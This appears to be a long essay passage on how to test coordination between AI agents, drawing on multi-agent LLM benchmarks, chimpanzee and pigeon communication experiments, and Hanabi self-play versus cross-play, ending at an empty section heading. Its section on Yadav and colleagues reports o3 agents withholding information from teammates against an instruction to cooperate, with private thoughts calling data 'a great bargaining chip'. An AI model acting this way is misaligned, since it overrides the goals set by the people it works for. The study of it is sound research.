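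Two people singing a duet show mutual responsiveness if each tries to respond to what the other intends and does, and each knows that the other is trying too. They are committed to the joint activity if each intends that they sing the duet together. Each also has to intend that their plans for their own parts "mesh". Two cooks may both intend to make pumpkin soup together, but their subplans conflict if one means to bake the pumpkin and the other means to boil it raw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bratman doesn't explicitly require the subplans to mesh in fact, though he does require the partners' intentions to lead to the activity through mutual responsiveness.

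Commitment to mutual support is a readiness to help the other person do their part. Bratman required only a weak version, in which each partner would help in at least some cases where help is needed.

Bratman also observed that two people can paint a house together without acting cooperatively. Perhaps neither knows what the other is doing, or both know and neither cares. The finished house looks the same whether or not they cooperated. Similarly, a benchmark that checks only whether the soup arrived doesn't show whether the agents cooperated.

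Drivers who keep to the right meet Lewis's standard but not Bratman's, since they have no joint activity to be committed to. Coordination here includes Bratman's responsiveness but not his commitments, which belong to cooperation. Grosz and Kraus (1996) made a similar distinction in early work on AI teams, treating collaboration as a special type of coordinated activity in which the participants work jointly towards a shared goal.

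An experimenter can look for the behavior that would go with intentions, even though it's debatable whether a language model has any. The experimenter can change what the partner does and see whether the agent changes its own part, or get the partner into difficulty and see whether the agent helps. In Collab-Overcooked, Alice both adjusted its part and helped Bob, in a small way, when it added the step that Bob had left out of a request.

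### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could use these distinctions to argue that success under resource isolation shows very little:

1. To succeed under isolation, a team only needs the right items and information to cross between the agents.
2. A fixed rule can make them cross.
3. Coordination includes coping where the rule gives out.
4. So success under isolation doesn't show that the agents coordinated.

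The problem with the first premise is that an agent has to work out what "the right items" are and when to ask for them, which is most of the work. Bob could format every request perfectly and still fail by asking for pumpkin slices before Alice had a pumpkin. A team that sent everything over just in case would run out of time.

This is a good reason to take success seriously, but much of what the task requires isn't specific to teams. A super agent making the same soup would also have to realize that it needed slices next, though it would cut them itself instead of asking for them. Splitting the task between agents means each must also know what its partner can do and has already done. Success is therefore evidence of planning ability, and of attention to the partner only to the extent that the task requires it.

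The second premise is almost trivially true. A small kitchen has a finite number of possible situations, so one could list the best action for each, and that list would be a fixed rule. Every program follows some rule in this sense, including one that coordinates very well. The premise supports the argument only if the rule is short and takes little account of what the partner is like.

Whether such a rule exists depends on the test, and researchers can find out by writing the rule as a program and running it. If a few lines of code score as well as the best team, the score can't distinguish coordination from following a protocol. The sceptic's second premise is in doubt for any test where nobody can write such a program.

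The objection to the third premise comes from Lewis. Drivers who all keep to the right are coordinating, even if they have never had to deal with a broken traffic light. If following a shared rule is enough to count as coordination, then a team that succeeds by following a protocol has coordinated, and the argument fails.

But this only shows that "coordination" can refer to an outcome as well as to an ability. People who test AI teams are usually interested in the ability, since they want to know how the agents would do with another partner or in another kitchen. Even Lewis's driver has some of this ability, since she would switch sides of the road in Britain. So the premise seems right for this purpose, provided it requires agents to cope with some changes and not with every possible one.

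How strongly a pass supports coordinating ability also depends on whether the agents had to find the rule themselves. An agent that can coordinate might pass a test 90% of the time. If the prompt contains a suitable rule, an agent that can only follow given rules might also pass 90% of the time, and a pass is then no evidence of coordination. If the prompt leaves the rule out and the rule-follower's pass rate drops to 30%, a pass favors coordination by three to one.

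### Telling the partner everything

In *AsymPuzl*, Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025) built a puzzle that a very short rule can solve, but their prompt didn't give the agents that rule. Two agents, again called Alice and Bob, have to put a set of colored shapes in the right order. Alice sees the shapes in the correct order but not their colors. Bob sees which color goes with each shape, but in a random order. On each turn, Alice sends a message and edits its own answer, and then Bob does the same. They succeed if both answers are right within the turn limit, which is twice the number of shapes. The puzzle has information asymmetry but no resource isolation, since the agents exchange only messages.

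With five shapes, each agent faces 5! = 120 possible arrangements, or about 6.9 bits of missing information. With 20 shapes, it is missing about 61 bits. A silent agent with ten turns could try at most ten of the 120 arrangements, so guessing works much less well than it did in the Einstein puzzles. But the protocol "tell your partner everything you know, then fill in what your partner tells you" solves a puzzle of any size in two turns. One would expect this from Pynadath and Tambe's result that no policy beats reporting every observation when sending messages carries no penalty.

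The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. "Feedback" here means the program told both agents whose part of the puzzle was already right.

| Model | One agent with all the clues, 5 shapes | Pair without feedback, 5 shapes | Pair with feedback, 5 shapes | Pair with feedback, 20 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 4.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OSS-120B | 100 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
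| Claude 3.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 43.3 | 80.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 usually shared everything they had and finished in two turns. The other models tended to pass on one fact at a time, and the two weakest mostly ignored their partner's messages. The first column shows how each model did alone, a baseline the Collab-Overcooked preprint lacks, and it makes the failures much easier to interpret. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo solved every five-shape puzzle alone but none as a pair, so the puzzles weren't too hard for it.

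Some failures came from mistakes about what the partner could see. In early trials, several agents didn't share their information. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents expected their partner to see their edits, so they stated in the prompt that only the message would get through. Even then, in one game with GPT-4o, Alice asked Bob to confirm an arrangement he couldn't see. Bob answered with a new order, although only Alice knew the order.

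More feedback didn't always help. When the program also told each agent which of its partner's positions were wrong, Claude 3.5's success rate fell from 83.3% to 36.7%. Neither agent can see its partner's answer, so a list of the partner's mistakes is hard to use.

The prompt told each agent what its partner knew and instructed it to communicate. The instructions didn't specify sending everything at once, so GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 deserve some credit for choosing a good protocol. But this protocol barely requires the agents to respond to each other. Alice could send the same first message whoever Bob was and whatever he did. The puzzle is therefore a clear example of the sceptic's second premise, and the perfect scores are only weak evidence of coordination. The lower scores are more informative, because the models that got them failed a task they could have solved by following a one-sentence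 rule.

### Ten agents and a three-line script

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, wrote the rule as a program and ran it. In their game, ten agents work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds, taking turns in a new random order each round. There are 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with different ones. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A completed task earns $10,000, and a new one replaces it.

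A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can make unlimited requests and send unlimited pieces for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. They can also send false values, and the agent that uses those values receives the penalty.

The agents have the same abilities but different information, so this is another case of information asymmetry. Any agent could complete any task once it had the right pieces of information, but in practice the agents need each other. If each starts with ten pieces, the chance that a random task needs only pieces the agent already has is about one in 19,000.

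The prompt tells every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. If agent *i* completes nᵢ tasks, its own revenue and the total are

Rᵢ = $10,000 × nᵢ  and  W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

Answering a request can raise W by helping another agent finish a task, but it doesn't change the sender's own Rᵢ. A selfish agent therefore has no reason either to answer or to refuse. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch between the instruction and the agent's own payoff the "instruction-utility gap". The gap makes the game a better test of willingness to cooperate than Overcooked-AI, where both cooks get the same reward.

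The script has three lines:

1. Request every missing piece from every agent listed as holding it.
2. Send any piece that another agent requests.
3. Submit a task as soon as all its pieces have arrived.

An agent asks in one round and submits in the next, so 10 agents each completing 2 tasks per two-round cycle should finish about 200 tasks in 10 cycles. The script averaged 204, because pieces spread through the team and some later tasks needed fewer requests. Yadav and colleagues treat 204 as the maximum and call the script "perfect play".

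The real ceiling is probably higher. Under the rules Yadav and colleagues describe, every agent could send all its pieces to everybody in the first round, without waiting for a request. From the second round on, each agent would hold everything and could submit both its tasks on every turn, for a total of about 380 tasks (10 agents × 2 tasks × 19 rounds). GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 found this same plan in AsymPuzl, but no team of ten language models scored above 204 in Yadav and colleagues' 20-round games. Agents could therefore have outdone the supplied protocol by considering what they would lose by sharing, but none did.

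The script also still works after some changes of situation. With 20 agents instead of ten, it completed 400 tasks, almost twice as many. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 161 to 293, a slightly smaller share of the script's total than with ten agents, and DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks than it had with ten. To show where the rule fails, the sceptic has to pick a change that it doesn't cover, such as a partner that sends false values, which the script would submit just as it submits true ones. All the agents in each run used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would handle an unfamiliar partner.

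### Asking and answering

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 five times each, then repeated the runs with half of the exchange automated. In one version, a program made all the requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, a program truthfully answered every request, and the agents decided what to ask for. In both, the agents still had to submit their own tasks. The last three columns give the tasks completed as a share of the script's 204.

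| Model | Tasks completed | Agents ask and answer | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
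| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The paper's title refers to the surprising result that o3 did much worse than o3-mini, a weaker model. Across all eight models, a general measure of ability barely correlated with the number of tasks completed (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, so it is safer to say that capability doesn't predict cooperation than that more capable models cooperate less.

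The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support the objection to the sceptic's first premise. It did well when a program made the requests and badly when a program answered them, which suggests that it was willing to share but poor at asking. A model can lack the skill of working out what to ask for, and asking for all of it, even when its partners are perfectly helpful.

o3 showed the opposite pattern. When answers were guaranteed, it performed nearly as well as the script, so it knew how to ask and how to submit. When a program asked on its behalf, it did not improve on its original result. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were held back mainly by a failure to cooperate.

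That seems right for o3 but doubtful for o3-mini. If withholding had been o3-mini's only problem, perfect requests should have raised its score or left it unchanged, but its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. In that condition its agents submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they already had all the pieces, down from 95%, which is a different failure from withholding. Perhaps the stream of automatic requests distracted the agents.

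The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding, bargaining and putting oneself first, and found them in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and 0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's. Although the game has no market, o3 wrote that one piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip".

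A word search is crude because it also counts harmless uses of words such as "leverage". Yadav and colleagues may also be too confident that the withholding was deliberate strategy and not a misunderstanding. In one thought they quote, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need". Senders always keep their copy, so this agent seems to have wrongly assumed that it would lose whatever it sent.

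### The script in words

Yadav and colleagues then added the script to the prompt in plain language, telling the agents to request all the information they needed from those who had it, send information to agents who requested it, and submit each task as soon as they could. They also tested two other changes separately. One paid the sender a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information it shared. The other limited what the agents could see. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

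| Model | Original prompt | Script in the prompt | Bonus for sharing | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

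Every model did better with the script, and three of them (GPT-5-mini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1) completed between 78% and 99% more tasks. But none reached 204, and even the best, DeepSeek-R1, completed only 82% as many tasks as the program that carried out the same three instructions.

GPT-4.1-mini and o3 fell short for different reasons. GPT-4.1-mini submitted less than half of the tasks for which it had every piece. The instruction to answer requests had no visible effect on how often o3 answered them, which was 57% of the time, compared with 60% before. Its output rose mainly because it submitted more of the tasks it could finish.

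Several agents may hold the same piece, and one reply is enough, so an unanswered request isn't always a sign of withholding. DeepSeek-R1 also answered only 57% of requests, yet it completed 166 tasks. With o3, though, the effect of the bonus and the private thoughts both suggest withholding. A small payment for sharing nearly tripled its output, to 100 tasks, while an instruction to share raised it only to 63. Since o3 could already ask and submit, and shared more when paid to, it probably lacked willingness more than skill.

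Yadav and colleagues conclude from this that explicit protocols help models that lack competence and small incentives help models that lack willingness. Their figures fit this only loosely. They count GPT-5-mini among the unwilling models, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the incentive.

The effects of limited visibility are harder to explain, because the experiment removed the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts at the same time. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hiding the revenues may have made some models less competitive, but a shorter prompt could also have helped. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 132 tasks to 112, though its scores varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

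The 204 tasks support the sceptic. A three-line program with no understanding of its partners outscored every team of language models, so a high score in this game wouldn't have shown that a team could coordinate beyond those rules. The runs with the script in the prompt are harder to reconcile with the sceptic's argument, which treats following a protocol as the easy part. Several models were given the whole protocol and still scored well below the program, and at least one seems to have done so partly because it withheld information it could have shared without losing anything. A team that matched the program would therefore have shown that its agents can follow a shared rule reliably, and will do so even when they gain nothing themselves.

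## The same test given to chimpanzees and pigeons

Around 1980, psychologists had a similar dispute over whether two chimpanzees that asked each other for tools understood what they were doing or had only learned a series of steps. The sceptics tested this with pigeons, much as Yadav and colleagues used a three-line script to find out how far simple rules could go.

### Asking for a tool

Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen (1978), in *Linguistically mediated tool use and exchange by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, put one chimpanzee in front of food that it could get only with a tool and gave six tools to another. The first chimpanzee used a graphic symbol on a keyboard to ask for a tool, the second chose one and handed it over, and the two shared the food. The chimpanzees also swapped roles.

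The design resembles resource isolation. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues open a later reprint of the paper by paraphrasing the linguist Leonard Bloomfield's idea that, in the basic situation of language, A gets B to do something useful to A that A can't do alone.

The pair got the right tool 92% of the time, even with no experimenter in the room, so they weren't relying on cues from people. When the researchers switched off the keyboards, the chimpanzees could still see and hear each other, gesture and call out, but accuracy fell to 10%. Choosing at random among six tools would give about 17%. So without the symbols the provider apparently didn't know which tool to hand over, and the task must have divided information as well as tools.

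Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees understood what the symbols were for. They argued that there was little controlled evidence of the same understanding in Washoe and Sarah, two chimpanzees that other researchers had taught to use signs and tokens.

The experimenters' own chimpanzees had a lot of training. According to Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka's *Chimpanzees' flexible targeted helping based on an understanding of conspecifics' goals* (2012), the experimenters trained the animal that needed a tool to pick the matching symbol, and the animal with the tools to hand over whichever one the symbol stood for. The training also shaped the giving and sharing.

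### Jack and Jill

The pigeon experiment was a response to a second chimpanzee study, which the same group published in *Science* in 1978. In that study, the chimpanzees had to share information rather than tools. Only one chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide some food, and it then named the food with a symbol. If the other chimpanzee asked for the same food by its symbol, both got to eat it.

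Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, divided information too. Two pigeons stood on either side of a clear partition, each with its own panel of keys. A light behind a curtain on Jill's side was red, green or yellow, and Jack needed to know which. (Both birds were male. The names come from a story of Bloomfield's in which Jill asks Jack to get her an apple.) Each exchange had five steps:

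1. Jack pecks a key marked WHAT COLOR?, which lights up.
2. Jill looks through the curtain at the hidden light.
3. Jill pecks the key marked R, G or Y, which also lights up.
4. Jack pecks a key marked THANK YOU, which gives Jill some grain.
5. Jack pecks the key of the matching color, and a machine gives Jack some grain.

The researchers trained the birds separately for five weeks. Jill learned to peck the right letter for each color, and Jack learned to peck the right color for each letter. The researchers then gradually moved Jill's colored lights back into a recess, to a depth of five centimeters, and drew a curtain across it. Jill learned to push its head through the slits in the curtain. Jack learned to ask for a letter before decoding it, and finally to thank Jill for the letter before decoding it. In *Animal Communication* (1981), Epstein calls this last requirement, step 12 of the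 training, "chaining", which means linking actions so that each leads to the next and only the whole series earns food.

In their first session together, both birds were correct on more than half the trials, compared with 11% for random pecking. The birds distracted each other, so the researchers housed them together. Five days later, the birds were correct on more than 90% of trials. The researchers then covered Jill's letter keys for a session of 135 trials, and Jack's accuracy fell to 30%.

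| | Chimpanzees with tools | Pigeons with colors |
|---|---|---|
| What one animal had and the other lacked | The tools | Knowledge of the hidden color |
| Possible answers | 6 (2.6 bits) | 3 (1.6 bits) |
| Accuracy with symbols | 92% | Over 90% |
| Accuracy without symbols | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy expected from guessing without symbols | 17% | 33% |

Epstein and colleagues wrote that the pigeons had held a "sustained and natural conversation", but explained it without mentioning meaning. Jack pecked WHAT COLOR? because doing so had reliably led to a lit letter, and when a letter was lit, pecking THANK YOU and then a color had led to food. Jill looked behind the curtain because looking and then pecking a letter had been rewarded whenever WHAT COLOR? was lit. They added that one could explain the chimpanzees' behavior, and comparable human language, in a similar way.

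The birds also did things nobody had trained them to do. If one was slow, the other often pecked hard at the partition. Epstein (1981), in *On Pigeons and People*, preferred a simpler explanation for Jill's pecking than impatience: Jack's movements at that point regularly came just before food, and pigeons tend to peck at things that predict food.

### What the pigeons show

The pigeons show that trained steps are enough to produce the outward exchange, so seeing one animal ask, another answer and both get fed doesn't prove that either understands the symbols. Switching off the symbols shows that the information traveled through them and not through gestures or sounds. It doesn't show understanding, because a chain of trained steps would break down at the same point.

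It doesn't follow that the chimpanzees worked the same way. Epstein criticizes computer models of the mind on the grounds that many different programs can do the same job, so matching behavior can't show which one is running. The same objection applies to pigeons as models of chimpanzees. For his own method, Epstein claims only that if a certain history of training produces a behavior in pigeons, it may be enough to produce that behavior in another species, and that the case is stronger if the other species really had such a history.

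People had trained the chimpanzees to ask, to give and to share, which makes the sceptical account of their performance quite plausible. But explaining how an animal learned something doesn't settle what it now understands. Epstein and colleagues think their kind of explanation also covers human speech. If it does, it must be compatible with understanding, unless people don't understand each other.

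Epstein's more specific objections to the chimpanzee work concern the food study, and some of them don't apply to the tool exchange. He pointed out that the second chimpanzee might have only repeated the symbol the first had used. That wouldn't work for a chimpanzee holding six tools, because it has to choose the tool the symbol stands for. He also complained that the experimenters had started every exchange, but this objection is weaker for the tool exchange, because the pair did well with nobody else in the room. He added that when the chimpanzees shared food, one passed it over to avoid a scolding or a slap, which is a good reason not to treat the sharing as a sign of generosity.

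The chimpanzee researchers used role reversal as part of their case, since an animal that has memorized only the steps for asking shouldn't be able to take over the giving. Epstein and colleagues hadn't tried this with the pigeons and said that it wasn't essential to demonstrating communication. They later trained each bird in the other's job, and both learned it. An animal that can play both roles may therefore just have learned two sets of steps, so reversal is strong evidence only if the animal takes on the second role without separate training. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues report that their chimpanzees swapped "readily", which suggests that they found it easy but doesn't show whether they had been trained in each role.

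It was also unclear whether the chimpanzees used the symbols as names. A chimpanzee might learn that pressing a certain key gets it a stick without learning that the symbol stands for sticks. The chimpanzee researchers found that the animals at first tied tool names closely to what the tools did, and that they had difficulty when training began with naming objects. Ristau (1983), in *Symbols and indication in apes and other species?*, a comment on the group's later work, was still concerned about the difference between naming and requesting. She asked for tests outside the usual routine that let an animal use its symbols spontaneously and in new ways. For instance, one could teach both chimpanzees the name of a seventh tool away from the exchange, then set up food that only this tool can reach. If they asked for it and handed it over at the first attempt, they wouldn't be repeating an exchange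 they had practiced.

Even that result wouldn't rule out an explanation based on training, because trained skills can combine in new ways. Once Jack and Jill had learned both roles, the researchers removed the partition and put each bird in the chamber alone, with both panels. Within about 20 minutes, and with no further training, the birds were using the letters as notes to themselves. A bird looked at the hidden color, pecked the matching letter although it no longer had to, walked across the chamber, glanced back at the lit letter and pecked the right color. The birds stopped pecking letters when the researchers removed the curtain that hid the color, and started again when they put it back. Success with a new tool would therefore count against the idea that the chimpanzees were following one fixed chain, but not against the broader idea that reward had built up all the skills they used.

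### Passing tools without training

Much later, researchers in Kyoto put pairs of chimpanzees in neighboring booths with a hole in the clear wall between them (Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka, 2009, *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*). One chimpanzee needed a stick to pull in a container of juice, and the other needed a straw to drink from a container fixed to the wall. The researchers gave each chimpanzee the tool its partner needed. The chimpanzees had practiced both tasks, but nobody had trained them to pass tools or given them symbols.

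The chimpanzees passed a tool in 59% of cases. When each already had the right tool, they did so only once, so they weren't just handing things around for fun. Most transfers followed a request, usually an arm through the hole. Chimpanzees got the tool in 82% of trials when they asked for it and 23% when they didn't. Seeing a partner reach for the juice without a stick didn't change how often a chimpanzee offered one unasked.

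This is some evidence of willingness to help, because the helper got no juice. In a second experiment with mothers and their offspring, one animal was the giver for 24 trials in a row, so it couldn't expect a tool in return. Givers still handed over the tool about 90% of the time. In the first experiment, mothers and offspring gave each other tools in 85% of trials, but unrelated females did so in only 33%, mostly with the lower-ranking animal giving to the higher-ranking one.

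A helper with only one tool to give couldn't choose the wrong one, so the 2012 experiment gave the helper a tray with both tools and five other objects, such as a brush and a hose, that were useless for either task. The partner had either the stick task or the straw task. The wall was transparent for 48 trials and opaque for the next 48. For three of the five helpers, the researchers then made it transparent again, to check that the order of the conditions didn't explain the results.

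The table shows whether a helper's first choice between stick and straw depended on the partner's task. The figure in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the choice did not depend on the task.

| Helper | Transparent wall | Opaque wall | Transparent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai | Yes (0.015) | No (0.54) | Yes (0.008) |
| Cleo | Yes (0.031) | No (0.61) | Yes (under 0.001) |
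| Pal | Yes (0.008) | Unclear (0.084) | Yes (0.002) |
| Ayumu | Yes (0.004) | Yes (under 0.001) | Not tested |
| Pan | No (0.48) | No (0.44) | Not tested |

Ayumu did well with the opaque wall because he stood up and looked through the hole before choosing. Pan mostly offered the brush, regardless of what her partner needed.

The helpers were just as willing when they couldn't see, offering something in 96% of trials with the opaque wall and 91% with the transparent one. Their partners didn't ask significantly less often with the opaque wall either. The helper could evidently tell from an arm through the hole that its partner wanted something, but not what. In one trial with the opaque wall, which Yamamoto and colleagues filmed, Cleo first offered her mother a straw. Her mother kept asking, and Cleo handed her a hose, a brush and finally the stick she needed. Because a helper can eventually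 provide the right tool by offering one object after another, the researchers counted only the first offer.

Together with the keyboard experiment, this suggests that chimpanzees need symbols when the helper can't otherwise tell which tool to pass. When the wall was transparent, the helper could see which tool its partner needed and required only a prompt. When the wall was opaque or the keyboards were off, the helper didn't know which tool to pass, and its partner's gestures didn't show which one.

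Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees understood their partners' goals, and that their help was "neither a programmed behavior nor an automatic stimulus response". The experiment rules out the training in asking and giving that made the 1978 results hard to interpret, but it doesn't quite establish this conclusion. All the helpers were experts at both tasks, so a helper that saw the straw task might have picked up the straw because it would have used one itself. Ayumu's behavior is harder to explain this way, because he looked through the hole to find out what the task was before choosing, but he was only one animal.

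Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, tried to separate these explanations by including cases where the helper and its partner needed different tools. Across six pairs of chimpanzees, the only transfers came from one mother, who gave her daughter a tool twice, so there was little to analyze. The chimpanzees didn't pass tools even in a version where the helper could get its own grapes only by handing over the right tool, so a lack of generosity can't be the whole explanation. In that version, all the female bonobo pairs passed tools consistently.

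The choice of animals may explain part of the difference from the Kyoto results. All the pairs in the 2012 experiment were mothers and offspring, and the researchers had chosen them because they had often given each other tools before. Nolte and Call chose pairs that got along well, but only one of their chimpanzee pairs, a mother and daughter, passed any tools.

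## Coordinating without an agreed protocol

If a team succeeds only because its members share a fixed protocol, its score should fall when an experimenter removes the protocol or replaces a partner. Some drop is normal, because in many games strangers can't match partners who have agreed on a plan, no matter how good the strangers are at coordinating. So it helps to know both the original team's score and the best score strangers could get.

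### A code for Hanabi

Researchers have often run this test with Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players win or lose together. Players hold their four or five cards facing outwards, so they see every hand but their own. The team tries to build five piles, one for each color, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, a player points out all of one partner's cards of a certain color or number, as in "your first and third cards are red". The team starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard. Three wrong plays end the game.

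Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to specify both the color and number of all 25 cards it needs. Players can overcome this limit by agreeing in advance on a code that lets each of them learn something different from the same hint.

The idea comes from puzzles about hats. Suppose three players each wear a black or a white hat and can see the others' hats but not their own. Without talking, they must all guess their own color at the same moment. If they guess at random, they are all right one time in eight. Under the "even-odd" strategy, each player names the color that would make the total number of white hats even. If the hats are white, white and black, the first two players each see one white hat and say "white", while the third sees two and says "black". All three are right if the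 total is even and wrong if it is odd, so the group succeeds half the time. *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game* (2025) proves that no strategy can do better. Each player is still right only half the time, as with random guessing, but the group does better because the players are always right or wrong together.

A stranger might have learned to make the total *odd*, a rule that works just as well in the stranger's own team. If that stranger replaces one of the players here, the stranger is wrong whenever the other two are right, so the chance that all three succeed drops from one half to zero.

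In Hanabi, the player giving a hint can see everyone else's cards. HatBot, a program for five-player games, uses a fixed rule to work out the best action for each of the other four players. Each of them holds four cards and can play or discard any one, so there are eight possible actions, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, because a hint can go to any of four players and can name a color or a number. These are numbered 0 to 7 too. The program adds up the numbers of the four recommended actions, divides by eight and gives the hint whose number matches the remainder.

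Suppose the recommended actions are 3, 5, 0 and 6. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives hint number 6. The second partner can see the other three partners' cards and works out that their actions are 3, 0 and 6, which add up to 9. Of the numbers from 0 to 7, only 5 can be added to 9 to leave a remainder of 6, so the second partner carries out action 5. The other three work out their own actions the same way. All four players learn what to do from one three-bit hint, and it may not matter which cards were red.

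HatBot averaged 22.56 points. WTFWThat, a program that uses a similar code to describe the cards themselves, averaged 24.89 with five players and got a perfect score in 91.5% of games. The best agent that had learned the game by trial and reward averaged 16.80. Another hat code reached 24.92, but only under a relaxed rule that lets players give hints matching no cards. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) points out that the normal rules can make it impossible to give the hint the code requires.

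People tend to play differently. In a move called the finesse, Ann tells Cal that one of his cards is a 2. The white pile is ready for a 2, so Cal will probably assume the card is white and play it. But it is the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. Ben, who plays before Cal, can see this. Ann's misleading hint makes sense only if Ben has the red 1 and can play it first, so he plays his newest card. Bard and colleagues argue that players could work this out without an established convention if they assume that all hints are meant to be useful. A convention still makes it easier, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses the finesse to show why it matters whether a player knows their partner's strategy.

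### Self-play and cross-play

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself or with the same partners it will have in the test. In *cross-play*, the experimenter pairs agents from separate training runs. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of building agents that work well with partners they have never trained with. Their designers may agree on a general training method, but not on what the agents should do in the game.

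Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual measurement. Train S agents separately and let every agent play every other, including its own copy. If J(i, j) is the score when agent i takes the first seat and agent j the second, then

self-play score = average of J(i, i)

cross-play score = average of J(i, j) for all i ≠ j

A large gap between the two means that the agents depend on habits they share only with their training partners.

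Bard and colleagues paired their ten best agents of one type in two-player Hanabi. Each scored at least 20 with its own copy, but scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, in some cases to almost nothing. Two equally good agents could have incompatible habits. One used color hints to signal that its partner could discard the fourth card, and another used different colors to signal which card to play. When the researchers paired learned agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program, SmartBot crashed because its partner made moves that its code did not allow for. The researchers didn't test the hat codes with unfamiliar partners, but they expected equally bad results.

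Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explained the problem with a much simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained in self-play learns to avoid the tenth lever and settles on one of the nine, because it can always match its own copy and score the full point. Two such agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest by its value.

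Other-play is a training method that prevents an agent from relying on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi, swapping all the reds and blues leaves the game unchanged, so other-play randomly shuffles the colors differently for each partner during training. Agents then can't rely on a habit like "red means discard", but they can still use the fact that two cards have the same color. The table shows average scores for twelve agents of each type. The "extra task" trained the agent to predict which of its own cards it could play or discard.

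| Training | With own copy | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column hardly varies, so it is almost no help in predicting how an agent will do with a new partner. The differences also show that it is possible to close most of the gap without losing skill at the game.

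Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. So good cross-play scores between such similar agents don't guarantee good play with people. Researchers usually test cross-play between separate runs of the same code, and Wolski and colleagues examined whether using separate versions of the code would change the results. They made eleven competent versions of an other-play agent for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and found almost no difference. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

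### Unfamiliar kitchens

Cross-play scores can also fall because agents lack practice in unfamiliar situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues (2025) investigated why agents did badly with new partners in Overcooked, long a popular test of zero-shot coordination. An agent trained only with its copy sees only the situations the two of them create, so it has not learned what to do when a new partner leaves an onion in an odd place or stands where the copy never stood. When the researchers added more of these situations to training, separately trained agents coordinated well. They concluded that most failures came from this lack of practice rather than any deeper difficulty in coordinating. The same cause may explain some of the trouble Carroll and colleagues' agents had with people in Coordination Ring.

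OvercookedV2 therefore adds chance and information asymmetry to the kitchen, so one cook may know something about the order that the other has to find out. Some layouts require partners to establish a convention during the game. Practice in more states helps less here, as the second row of the next table shows.

### Strangers in 2026

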